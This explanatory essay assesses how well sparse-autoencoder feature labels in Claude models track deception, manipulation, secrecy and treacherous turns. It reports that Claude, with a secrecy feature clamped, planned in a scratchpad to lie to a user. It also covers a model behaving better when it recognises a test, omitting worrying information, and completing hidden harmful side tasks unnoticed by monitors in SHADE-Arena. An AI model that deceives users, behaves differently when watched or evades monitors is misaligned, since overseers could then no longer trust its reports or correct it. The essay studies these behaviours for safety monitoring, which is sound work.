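| Feature | Name in the main text | Appendix label | What the five excerpts describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34M/21750411 | Influence / manipulation | Not listed | Staying on a boss's radar, getting into people's heads, winning a man's heart, regaining an official's favour |
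| 34M/29589962 | Treacherous turns | People exposing their true goals after a triggering event | Bait-and-switch deals, platforms that add advertising once they dominate, a prosecutor's broken promise |
| 34M/24580545 | Biding time / hiding strength | Biding time, laying low or pretending until the right moment | People waiting for revenge or a chance to fight back |
| 1M/268551 | Secrecy or discreetness | Not listed | Black ops, bloodshed out of sight, a pseudonymous donation, secret court orders |

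"Influence" fits all five excerpts for 34M/21750411, but "manipulation" fits only two, one about getting into people's heads and one about saying anything to get into someone's good graces. The other three are ordinary advice, such as how to keep a boss's attention while working from home or please a Bureau Chief with a house party. A detector based on this feature would probably flag sales training and dating columns. To test the narrower name, we could check whether the feature is much more active on a guilt trip than on an open argument for the same request.

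In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns against people because it has become strong enough. The excerpts for 34M/29589962 share this structure, in which one side keeps its word only until it no longer needs the other, though none of them mentions AI. In one, a company's buyer changes the terms once the deal is complete. In another, a prosecutor can break a promise once the accused has admitted the charges.

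The appendix label is more modest but in one way less accurate. The events in the excerpts all give one side an advantage over the other, whereas a "triggering event" could be a few drinks at a party. The label also mentions "true goals", but a prosecutor who breaks a promise may not have planned to. "Going back on a deal after gaining the upper hand" would fit better than either name. It is an open question whether the feature would also respond to an AI doing this. The code error feature responded to errors in Scheme as well as Python, but Templeton and colleagues published no similar test for betrayal.

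Feature 34M/24580545 responds to more than the word "bide" or "biding", which appears in only three of its five excerpts. In one of the other two, a man who wants retribution holds his peace for nearly ten years. In the other, people whose army is too weak put up with humiliation and stifle their tears. The excerpts share a plot in which someone wronged waits for the right moment, but nobody in them hides their strength. Testing the feature on a passage about an investor patiently waiting for prices to fall would show whether it also responds to waiting without a grievance.

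The secrecy feature covers good and bad reasons for keeping quiet. Of the five excerpts, one is about black ops and another suggests that a man could have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. None contains a lie. A doctor who protects patients' records is being discreet, and we wouldn't want a monitor to treat that as deception.

Templeton and colleagues' appendix also lists separate features that are more directly about deceit: those who are deceived (34M/31338952), people who trick others (34M/25989927), and people or institutions that mislead (34M/20985499). These labels describe deception from an observer's point of view. A feature for text that is itself a lie would be much harder to learn, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the writer knew, which usually isn't in the text.

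### Clamping the secrecy feature

Templeton and colleagues report that the features in this group seem to cause matching behaviour. For example, they clamped the secrecy feature to 5× its maximum and gave Claude a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning before it replies. In the scratchpad, Claude planned to keep a secret from the user and lie to them.

The lying goes further than the excerpts, which involve only concealment. The feature might represent deceit as well as discretion, or it might make Claude want, in a loose sense, to keep something secret, with lying just the way Claude found to do it. The researchers could have tested this by telling the clamped model that it was free to decline any question. If it then politely declined, the name "secrecy" would fit the feature, but if it still lied, the feature would need a stronger label.

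The plan, like the clearly labelled backdoor program, was easy to find, because Claude wrote it down in plain words. The experiment doesn't show that the feature would be active if Claude concealed something without writing about it.

The dictionary seems to have helped here, since secrecy was one of the five cases in which the paper's alternative to clamping gave no useful results. Templeton and colleagues also tried to interpret the alternative's directions from the passages that activated them most, but failed every time. They don't print any output from clamping the other three features in the table.

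### The word that Claude couldn't forget

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to correct a false answer. When they asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so. Claude can avoid mentioning the word but can't forget it, because a transformer computes each new token from the earlier ones, and the word stays available for as long as it remains in the conversation.

The researchers looked at the features active just before Claude's final reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas (1M/284095). The name closely fits all five of its excerpts, in which someone is torn, conflicted or in a quandary over subjects from an arbitration clause to a court case. When the researchers clamped the feature to 2× its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty (1M/560566) also produced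 an accurate answer, but the paper doesn't give the clamping strength or any excerpts for that feature.

The feature may have been responding to a conflict in the request rather than to one in Claude between obedience and honesty. Anthropic looked at the neighbours of a feature for "inner conflict", probably the same one, and found features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". Being asked to forget a word is a bit like a catch-22, because the request itself brings up the word. If the feature was responding to that, it would have been active whether or not Claude's answer was honest. Researchers could check this by comparing its activity before false and honest replies to the same kind of request.

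The correction may also depend less on the particular features than it seems to. Two features with quite different names had the same effect, which suggests that a small change was enough to make Claude give the honest answer. Clamping a few unrelated features to 2×, such as ones for cookery or train timetables, would show whether any change of that size would have the same effect, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

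Even so, the dictionary showed that a conflict feature was active here, which Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted. They compare this with research on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The network represented pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white, as researchers had first assumed. Someone looking for a representation of "lying" could make a similar mistake. A monitor built only from features with deception in their labels might have missed Claude's false claim, though they don't report whether any of those features were active.

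### Representing deception and deceiving

Claude's claim was false, but it may not have been a deception. To deceive someone, a speaker must have information that a claim is false and make it anyway so that the listener will believe it. Claude's corrected answer shows that the model had this information somewhere, but not that the information influenced the original answer. That answer may have just imitated the way people say "all right" when asked to forget a remark.

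In other experiments in the paper, Templeton and colleagues got false statements from Claude without clamping a deception feature. When they clamped a feature for dialogue and assistants (1M/80091) to −2× and asked Claude who it was, it replied, "I am a person who is here to help you." Claude had most likely stopped writing as an AI assistant and begun writing as an ordinary speaker, who in most text is a person. Clamping a feature for sycophantic praise made Claude congratulate a user on inventing the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

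Conversely, a feature for insincerity can be active when nobody has lied. When the researchers searched for features that are active on questions to Claude about itself, such as "How are you doing?", they found one (1M/620196) with a label about people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it. This is weak evidence that Claude is secretly unhappy, because people very often give that reply to the question, and representing it before any answer exists would help a model predict text.

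A deception feature is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a lie. Better evidence would combine three things:

- the model represents the truth while it says something false
- changing that representation changes the false statement
- the false statement depends on whether the listener could find out

The experiment with the forgotten word partly meets the first condition. It doesn't address the third, since the researchers didn't vary what the user knew.

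Templeton and colleagues suggested studying which features are active in a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to behave well until it sees a trigger. They also asked whether features could be used to detect when further training makes a model more likely to misbehave. Anthropic has since added a version of this second question to the tests it runs before releasing a new model.

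### Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers experiments on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) and changes in the model's internal representations during training. Evaluation awareness matters for deception because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards, which would make the test misleading even if the model never said anything false.

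Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features that seemed to represent something artificial or test-like about the situation were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested significantly less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training and influenced some of its behaviour even when the model didn't mention it.

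The increase in misbehaviour has at least two possible explanations. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Or the suppressed features may also have helped it detect that something was wrong, since features that respond to a contrived email could easily respond to a dishonest one too. Equally large changes along unrelated directions can show how much of the effect is general damage, but they can't separate these two explanations. That would require features that respond to artificial situations but not to real wrongdoing.

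Neither reading implies that the model is secretly scheming. As Transformer points out, it was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models with the features suppressed. Failing to mention a suspicion is also different from hiding it. People don't usually mention everything they notice about an exam, and a model asked to deal with some emails has no particular reason to comment on how realistic they are.

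Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, deals with deception more directly. It covers isolated cases of deception by omission, in which the model left out something its user would have wanted to know. In some cases, the model omitted worrying information about Anthropic. In others, it omitted worrying instructions it had received after a failure in its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. Anthropic followed up by monitoring feature activity.

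Features are useful for studying omissions because an answer that leaves something out may contain no false sentences. A reader who sees only a summary can't tell whether the model overlooked a paragraph, judged it unimportant or avoided it. Features could help rule out the first explanation by showing that the model represented the paragraph's content as it wrote. The other two are harder to tell apart. It would help to compare the activity of a concealment feature in this case with its activity when the same model leaves a boring paragraph out of a summary.

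The card also has a section on the "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". This is a serious problem for any monitor, because users often ask Claude to play a character, which can involve saying false things without deceiving anyone. There was already a hint of it in the 2024 appendix, where the label of feature 34M/23320237 covers both pretending to do things and lying about them. The two look much alike in stories, and a dictionary is unlikely to separate them unless the model does. An alarm based on such a feature could go off whenever a user asked for harmless roleplay.

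Anthropic used two kinds of monitoring more generally for Opus 4.5. Targeted monitoring follows features that researchers have chosen in advance, so it depends on their labels. Unsupervised model diffing compares versions of a model to find whatever has changed, without a list of concepts. Diffing could have caught a feature like the conflict feature in the forgetting experiment, whose label doesn't mention honesty. But someone still has to interpret the features it finds, and a large change may have a harmless cause, such as more training on customer service.

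### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, sparse autoencoder features were one of several tools for studying a model's internals. Anthropic experimented with them, along with attribution graphs and activation oracles, to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A researcher could ask it what the other model is trying to do and get an answer in words instead of a list of feature labels.

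The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, whose unsafe code feature had such surprising effects under steering, also involves features for manipulation and concealment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card's methods, gives these examples of labels:

| Label | An ordinary text that might also activate it |
|---|---|
| strategic manipulation | Advice on negotiating a salary |
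| avoiding suspicion | A plan for a surprise party |
| snooping and stealthy investigation | A detective story |
| guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | A memoir |
| security bypass | A locksmith's manual |

The right-hand column is conjecture, but the 2024 examples give reason to take it seriously. A feature labeled "influence / manipulation" was active on tips about impressing a boss, and one labeled "strategic manipulation" might be active on similar text.

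For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers used gradient attribution to find features that contributed causally to what the model did, which is a real improvement on searching mainly with prompts. If "avoiding suspicion" has a high attribution for an action, it probably has something to do with that action, whatever else it responds to. However, many features can have high attributions at once, and a researcher reading through them will notice "strategic manipulation" and may well pass over a feature for file names that had the same influence. A report that lists the striking labels therefore also needs to list the dull ones that ranked beside them.

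Anthropic also used features to monitor training. According to *Section 4b* of the third-party summary, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended), evaluation awareness and distress. It then periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. Dictionaries suit this task because one expensive training run supplies features for all four concepts and for any others that researchers think of later, while conventional probes would need a separate set of examples for each concept.

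Random sampling can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose that ten out of a million transcripts contain a serious deception, and that the pipeline samples 1% of all transcripts. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and the pipeline must then still recognise the deception. If there were 10,000 such transcripts, the sample would include about a hundred. The pipeline is therefore much better at finding habits than single incidents, though habits are also what training is most likely to reinforce.

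Anthropic trained the Mythos Preview autoencoder on one snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage after pretraining. The model keeps changing during post-training, so a feature that tracked deception in the snapshot might track it less well weeks later. Repeating the labelling on activity from several snapshots would show how stable the features are.

### How well supported the later labels are

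The system cards provide better evidence than the 2024 paper about whether features matter, but weaker evidence about whether their labels are right. For the 2024 paper's "treacherous turns" feature, anyone can read five excerpts, compare two labels, and browse a random sample of weaker activations online, which together show that the feature concerns broken deals more than AI takeovers. For the system cards' "strategic manipulation" feature, the evidence is mostly the label itself and the episodes in which researchers found the feature active.

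Those episodes are some evidence, especially the coding session that Anthropic reran many times with steering, but they can't replace looking at a feature across a broad set of contexts. Researchers who look at a feature because the model has just done something sneaky are likely to read sneakiness into its label. They also need to know how active the feature is during the thousands of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

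Publishing twenty contexts for each feature that a card relies on would take little space. Anthropic could also include random samples from lower activation bands, as it did in 2024. It may have reasons to withhold some training transcripts, but the public datasets used for the 2024 examples could supply most of the contexts.

### Tests that don't need features

Researchers can test much of what people want to know about deception from behaviour alone, without using a manipulation feature. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic generated responses to hundreds of ambiguous prompts, scored them with an automated tool, and had policy experts review the analysis. The model reliably refused to help with deceptive influence campaigns, including requests to invent fake online personas, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes complied.

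Other tests measure how well a model can deceive. SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and checks whether it can complete both without a monitor noticing. According to *Section 4b*, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions, the highest rate of any model tested, and in 13.8% of attempts under an upper-bound condition with a hidden scratchpad. In a test of keeping secrets from an investigator, it kept its secret through 100 turns of questioning about 15% of the time, second to Opus 4.6.

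These figures measure ability, so they don't show how often Mythos Preview would try to deceive anyone unprompted. But they are far easier to interpret than the effects of clamping a secrecy feature to 5×, because we know what the secret was, who was asking, and whether it came out.

Researchers can also read the model's written reasoning, which is how Templeton and colleagues discovered the planned lie. This works only if the reasoning is legible and reasonably complete. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic checked the model's extended thinking for encoded content. It also continued not to train on that thinking, because a model that learned to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could be harder to monitor.

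Features are most useful for the cases these methods miss, such as an omission that leaves no trace in the answer or the reasoning. Activation oracles are an alternative in these cases. An oracle's answer is easier to read than a dozen feature labels, but it comes from another language model, which may describe what a deceptive model would plausibly do rather than what the model under study is doing. A feature's label can also be wrong, but a reader who has the contexts that activate the feature can check the label against them.

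## How well the labels match the text that activates the features

A reader can spot a bad label from five excerpts drawn from a feature's twenty strongest activations, but those excerpts don't show how well a plausible label fits the rest of the text that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues measured that fit for four features, which concern the Golden Gate Bridge (34M/31164353), brain sciences (34M/9493533), tourist attractions (1M/887839) and transit infrastructure (1M/3). They published no such measurements for their bias, hate, scam or harm features.

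### The specificity rubric

For each of the four features, the researchers drew about 1,000 activations from the dictionary's training data. They had Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, score how well the feature's label fitted each one, and they checked some of the scores by hand. The last column of the table shows how the same rubric might apply to a feature labelled "scam emails".

| Score | Meaning | Invented example: the feature is active on... |
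|---|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the activating text | a supposed prince's request for bank details |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the activating text, or related to text near it | a complaint about junk mail |
| 1 | The label is only vaguely related, or fits a more distant part of the passage | a recipe some way below a warning about fraud |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage | a football report |

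Strong activations of all four features fitted their labels very well, but weaker ones fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why labels match the text less well when a feature activates weakly. A feature's strength may represent how likely it is that a concept is present, or the feature may respond strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. The dictionary may have separated some concepts badly, or overlapping directions may interfere with one another. A label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows up mainly at low activations.

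The transit infrastructure feature may well have a slightly wrong label. It is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Wormholes and through-holes are odd examples of transit infrastructure, but "ways of getting through or across something" would cover both.

The researchers chose these four features because their meanings are straightforward, and they say the four aren't representative. A hate feature would be much harder to score, because Claude would have to decide whether a passage expresses, reports or condemns racism, and whether the label was meant to cover all three.

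The rubric also can't detect a label that is too broad. If a feature were active only on credit card theft, the label "crime" would get full marks every time. A high score therefore wouldn't have shown whether "influence" or "manipulation" is the better name for 34M/21750411, because "influence" is broader and would score at least as well.

The researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus labelled each one, then used the label to predict its activation on new passages. The predictions were significantly better for features on average. In a separate test with the rubric, random features were also more specific than neurons from the previous layer. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but many of the feature labels could still be bad.

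### Strong and weak activations

Robert Aizi argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that naming a feature after the text that activates it most strongly gives a false sense of security. By his rough reading of Anthropic's graph, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits fewer than 10% of that feature's activations, and the typical activation is unrelated to the bridge.

As an invented example, suppose a feature has 1,000 activations, 50 strong and 950 weak. If 95% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones are on topic, then about 24% of all the activations are on topic (47.5 + 190 = 237.5). Someone who read only the twenty strongest would expect about 19 of them to be on topic and would think the label was excellent.

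Readers who browse Anthropic's online examples could easily miss this problem. The examples come from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so a high band with very few activations gets as much space as a low band with most of them. Aizi suggests that Anthropic state what share of a feature's activations each band contains.

Templeton and colleagues had already written in their paper that they weren't too concerned about very weak activations, because they didn't expect these to be especially meaningful and because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

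A commenter on Aizi's post proposed a measure that takes this reply into account, in which each activation counts in proportion to its strength. In the invented example, suppose the strong activations average 10 and the weak ones average 1. The weighted share on topic is then

$$\frac{50 \times 10 \times 0.95 + 950 \times 1 \times 0.20}{50 \times 10 + 950 \times 1} = \frac{665}{1450} \approx 46\%$$

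This is nearly twice the unweighted figure, but still less than half. If the weak activations averaged only 0.1, the share would be 83%. Whether the reply succeeds for a given feature therefore depends on how weak its weak activations are. In a later Transformer Circuits Thread post, Anthropic describes an interpretability test that uses a weighted score of this kind, and notes that the weighting favours strong activations.

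The claim that a more active feature has more effect on behaviour is roughly right for a single feature. Attribution multiplies a feature's activation by its connection to the output, so an activation ten times as strong has ten times the estimated effect if everything else stays the same. But the claim doesn't hold when comparing different features. In the Kobe Bryant example, the features for California and the Lakers were among the five most important, although dozens of other features were more active.

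The objection also matters more for monitoring than for steering. Aizi accepts that a feature known only from its strongest examples might be good enough for steering, because the researcher chooses how strong to make it. A monitor has to work with whatever activations the text produces. In the invented example, a monitor that ignored weak activations would be right about 95% of the activations it flagged, but it would miss 190 of the 237.5 on-topic activations, or 80%. For the hateful features, the missed cases could include subtler discrimination.

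### Measuring sensitivity

Aizi proposed searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and recording how active the feature is at each occurrence. This would be a simple test of the feature's sensitivity, meaning how often it activates when its concept is present.

Templeton and colleagues mostly did not measure sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its label, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would not activate on much of the matching text. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language they show, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

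Two months later, Anthropic published a preliminary study that avoided generating text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each and rated how relevant each of the four concepts was, from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a feature as detecting its concept if it was active on any token of a relevant snippet. They found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The other three features were inactive on most snippets that contained their concepts, including ones that people agreed were highly relevant.

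| Feature | Example of a snippet on which it was inactive | Relevance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Research on molecules that stop nerve fibres growing through scar tissue | 10 |
| Transit infrastructure | Forum posts about city traffic and tunnel-boring machines | 9 |
| Tourist attractions | Narration about the Cambodian temple of Angkor Wat | 9 |

Other features did better on the same snippets. A feature for the history of tourist attractions (1M/11480) was active in every snippet that Claude rated 9 or above for tourist attractions. Another was active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain sciences feature was not. Anthropic concluded that several features may together represent a broad concept, and that researchers should describe each one cautiously. But high sensitivity alone doesn't make a feature useful. The feature that responded to the most transit snippets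 was so hard to interpret that the researchers labelled it "unknown".

These results are a reason to use the safety list cautiously. The scam email feature could have a neighbouring feature that covers more scams, and the published examples wouldn't reveal it. The filtering method might not help either, because if about 20 million tokens of text contain too few mentions of a famous bridge, they probably contain even fewer instructions for making nerve agents.

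#### Sensitivity without labels

A feature can fail to activate on text that fits its label because the feature is unreliable or because the label is too broad. To separate these explanations, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collected 15 passages that activated a feature, asked a language model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it.

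The tests used dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Pythia-160M, two open models, so the figures don't describe Claude. Most features had high sensitivity. The average in Gemma 2 was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries of about a million. However, of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. Good examples and a good label therefore don't guarantee that a feature is reliable.

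The generated passages seem to have been fair tests. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

Some low scores could come from feature absorption, which Tian and colleagues describe as a known cause of poor sensitivity. A general mathematics feature may stay off in a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active and the sparsity penalty discourages using both. A general hate feature could stay off on a slur for the same reason.

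These averages are much higher than Anthropic's study might lead us to expect. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, and they also asked different questions. Anthropic asked whether a feature responds to everything its label covers, while Tian and colleagues asked whether it responds to more text like its own examples. If the two sets of features are at all alike, much of the apparent insensitivity in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from labels that are too broad.

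The comparison is also limited because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that often switched off when they shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample in the dictionaries of about a million features. Many features on Anthropic's safety list concern rare subjects and might not have passed this filter.

### Clamping as evidence for a label

Templeton and colleagues treat clamping as compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses its features. They base a label only on text where the feature is active, then clamp the feature where it is normally inactive. If the output fits, they have correctly predicted something they hadn't seen when they wrote the label.

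The best example is a feature for addition (1M/697189). It is active on the name of a function that adds two numbers and inactive on the same name when the function multiplies them. The researchers clamped it to 5× its maximum and asked Claude for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. A reader couldn't have predicted this mistake from a vague label such as "arithmetic".

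Most clamping results are less precise. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was clamped to 10× its maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This result is compatible with Aizi's objection because nearly all of the feature's ordinary activations are far weaker. Clamping also sets the feature's value regardless of the text, so it can't measure specificity or sensitivity. A feature that usually activates on irrelevant passages could still make Claude talk about the bridge when clamped to 10×.

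Clamping a feature also leaves related features unchanged, so the model has to work from a combination it would rarely, if ever, produce itself. An odd output may result from that combination as much as from the clamped feature's meaning, and a lack of effect wouldn't prove the label wrong.

People who knew the labels selected the published outputs. A fairer test would be to clamp ten features at the same strength and ask a judge to match the unlabeled outputs to a shuffled list of the ten labels. Random guessing would get one right on average. A perfect score would show only that the labels match the outputs' topics, and Anthropic's October 2024 study of social bias found that labels predict the topic of an effect better than its direction.

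### Features against directions from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues also compared clamping with steering the model along a direction computed from one or two example texts. They adjusted the steering strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsensical and raising it when nothing changed. The table shows the results for all seven concepts they tried.

| Concept | Feature steered usefully | Direction from examples steered usefully |
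|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy | Yes | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No |
| Code errors | Yes | No |
| Self-improving AI | Yes | No |
| Developing methamphetamine | Yes | No |

For the last five concepts, this is some evidence that not just any rough direction for the topic would have the features' effects. But in all seven cases, clamping the feature had already worked, and the researchers could find it quickly from one or two examples.

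The alternative is also at a disadvantage when it uses few examples, because two texts that differ in secrecy will usually differ in length, style and subject as well, and the computed direction includes all of these differences. With more examples, the accidental differences tend to cancel out. If they are independent, averaging over 100 pairs of texts would make them about a tenth as large as with one pair. A dictionary feature can be found with one or two examples, but only because Anthropic has already trained the dictionary on a very large amount of text.

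Templeton and colleagues accept that other methods, given more examples, may steer a model as well as features do, or better. They expect features to be most valuable for revealing concepts nobody had thought to look for. Nobody has an earlier idea of such a concept to compare with the label, so an accurate label is especially important.

### Research on automated labels

Claude wrote most of the labels on the safety list, and recent research has found many ways such labels can be wrong. The research studied features from models other than Claude, although a Claude model wrote some of the labels. Much of it examined labels from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions and examples of features in open models.

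*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of bad labels. Neuronpedia described one feature as instructions for web development, but the feature responded to the programming language Dart. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to match the original labels did not activate either feature. These examples were chosen to show the advantages of the paper's own labelling method, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

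Sometimes readers can't check a label. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features on Neuronpedia and found no record of activating text for three of them. The fourth feature's examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which didn't clearly fit its description.

Larger dictionaries need more precise labels. *FADE* (2025) found that a slightly inaccurate description might still match a feature in a small dictionary but fail in a larger one, where features are narrower. It also found many inaccurate Neuronpedia descriptions for a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is about 500 times that size. However, Anthropic used different models to write its labels, and *FADE* found that stronger models write better labels.

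Even an accurate label may not show the range of text it applies to. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied Gemma 3 features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. These features failed to activate on Serbian sentences with the same meaning up to four times as often as on reworded English. They failed to activate on Serbian in Cyrillic letters up to 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin letters.

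Karne recorded features only on the last token, so a feature that was active earlier in a sentence could count as a miss. Selecting the features with English and Russian also exaggerates the gap with Serbian. Still, the gap was not apparent from the labels. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked well in several languages, but it would be risky to assume that a hate feature with an English label works equally well in Serbian.

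#### Scores for individual labels

Researchers often score a label by asking a language model to predict a feature's activity from it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores are repeatable. They changed the source of the text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the label or the wording of the label, and scored the same features again. They then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from stable differences between features:

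$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

An ICC of 0.75 or more is good, and one below 0.5 is poor. The table gives results for simulation, which predicts a feature's activity at each token, and detection, which predicts whether a passage activates it. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, a larger open model.

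| What changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| Random sample | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

The wording made little difference, but a feature's simulation score in one random sample was almost no guide to its score in another. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. A feature's score might reasonably differ between computer code and encyclopaedia articles, but that can't explain changes between random samples from the same source.

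Anthropic used a method similar to simulation to compare features with neurons. Its conclusion is more reliable than these figures might suggest, because it compared averages over 100 features and 100 neurons, and van der Ben and colleagues found averages much more stable than individual scores. But if Anthropic had published one such score for its scam email feature, that score would have been weak evidence about the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues also tested only whether scores are repeatable, so their study doesn't show whether the scores are correct.

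The model that judges the labels is probably not the main weakness. In *C²R* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is a safer measure of agreement, since two judges can match often just because most of the answers are the same.

Some features may be impossible to label well. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which a dictionary divides a concept arbitrarily between two features. For example, two features might each respond to some mathematical terms, with no discernible reason for which terms go with which feature. The two entries on the safety list with nearly identical labels about modifying viruses could be a case of this. If so, no description could separate them.

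For features that have a clear meaning, a labelling model could test its descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) criticises methods that write a label in a single pass, because they often don't check it against new text and can miss features that respond to several patterns. Its system proposes several explanations, tests them on the feature and revises them over several rounds. Such a system could test the scam email feature on a prince's letter, a forged invoice, a shoe advertisement and a bank's warning, then rewrite the label to fit the texts that activated the feature.
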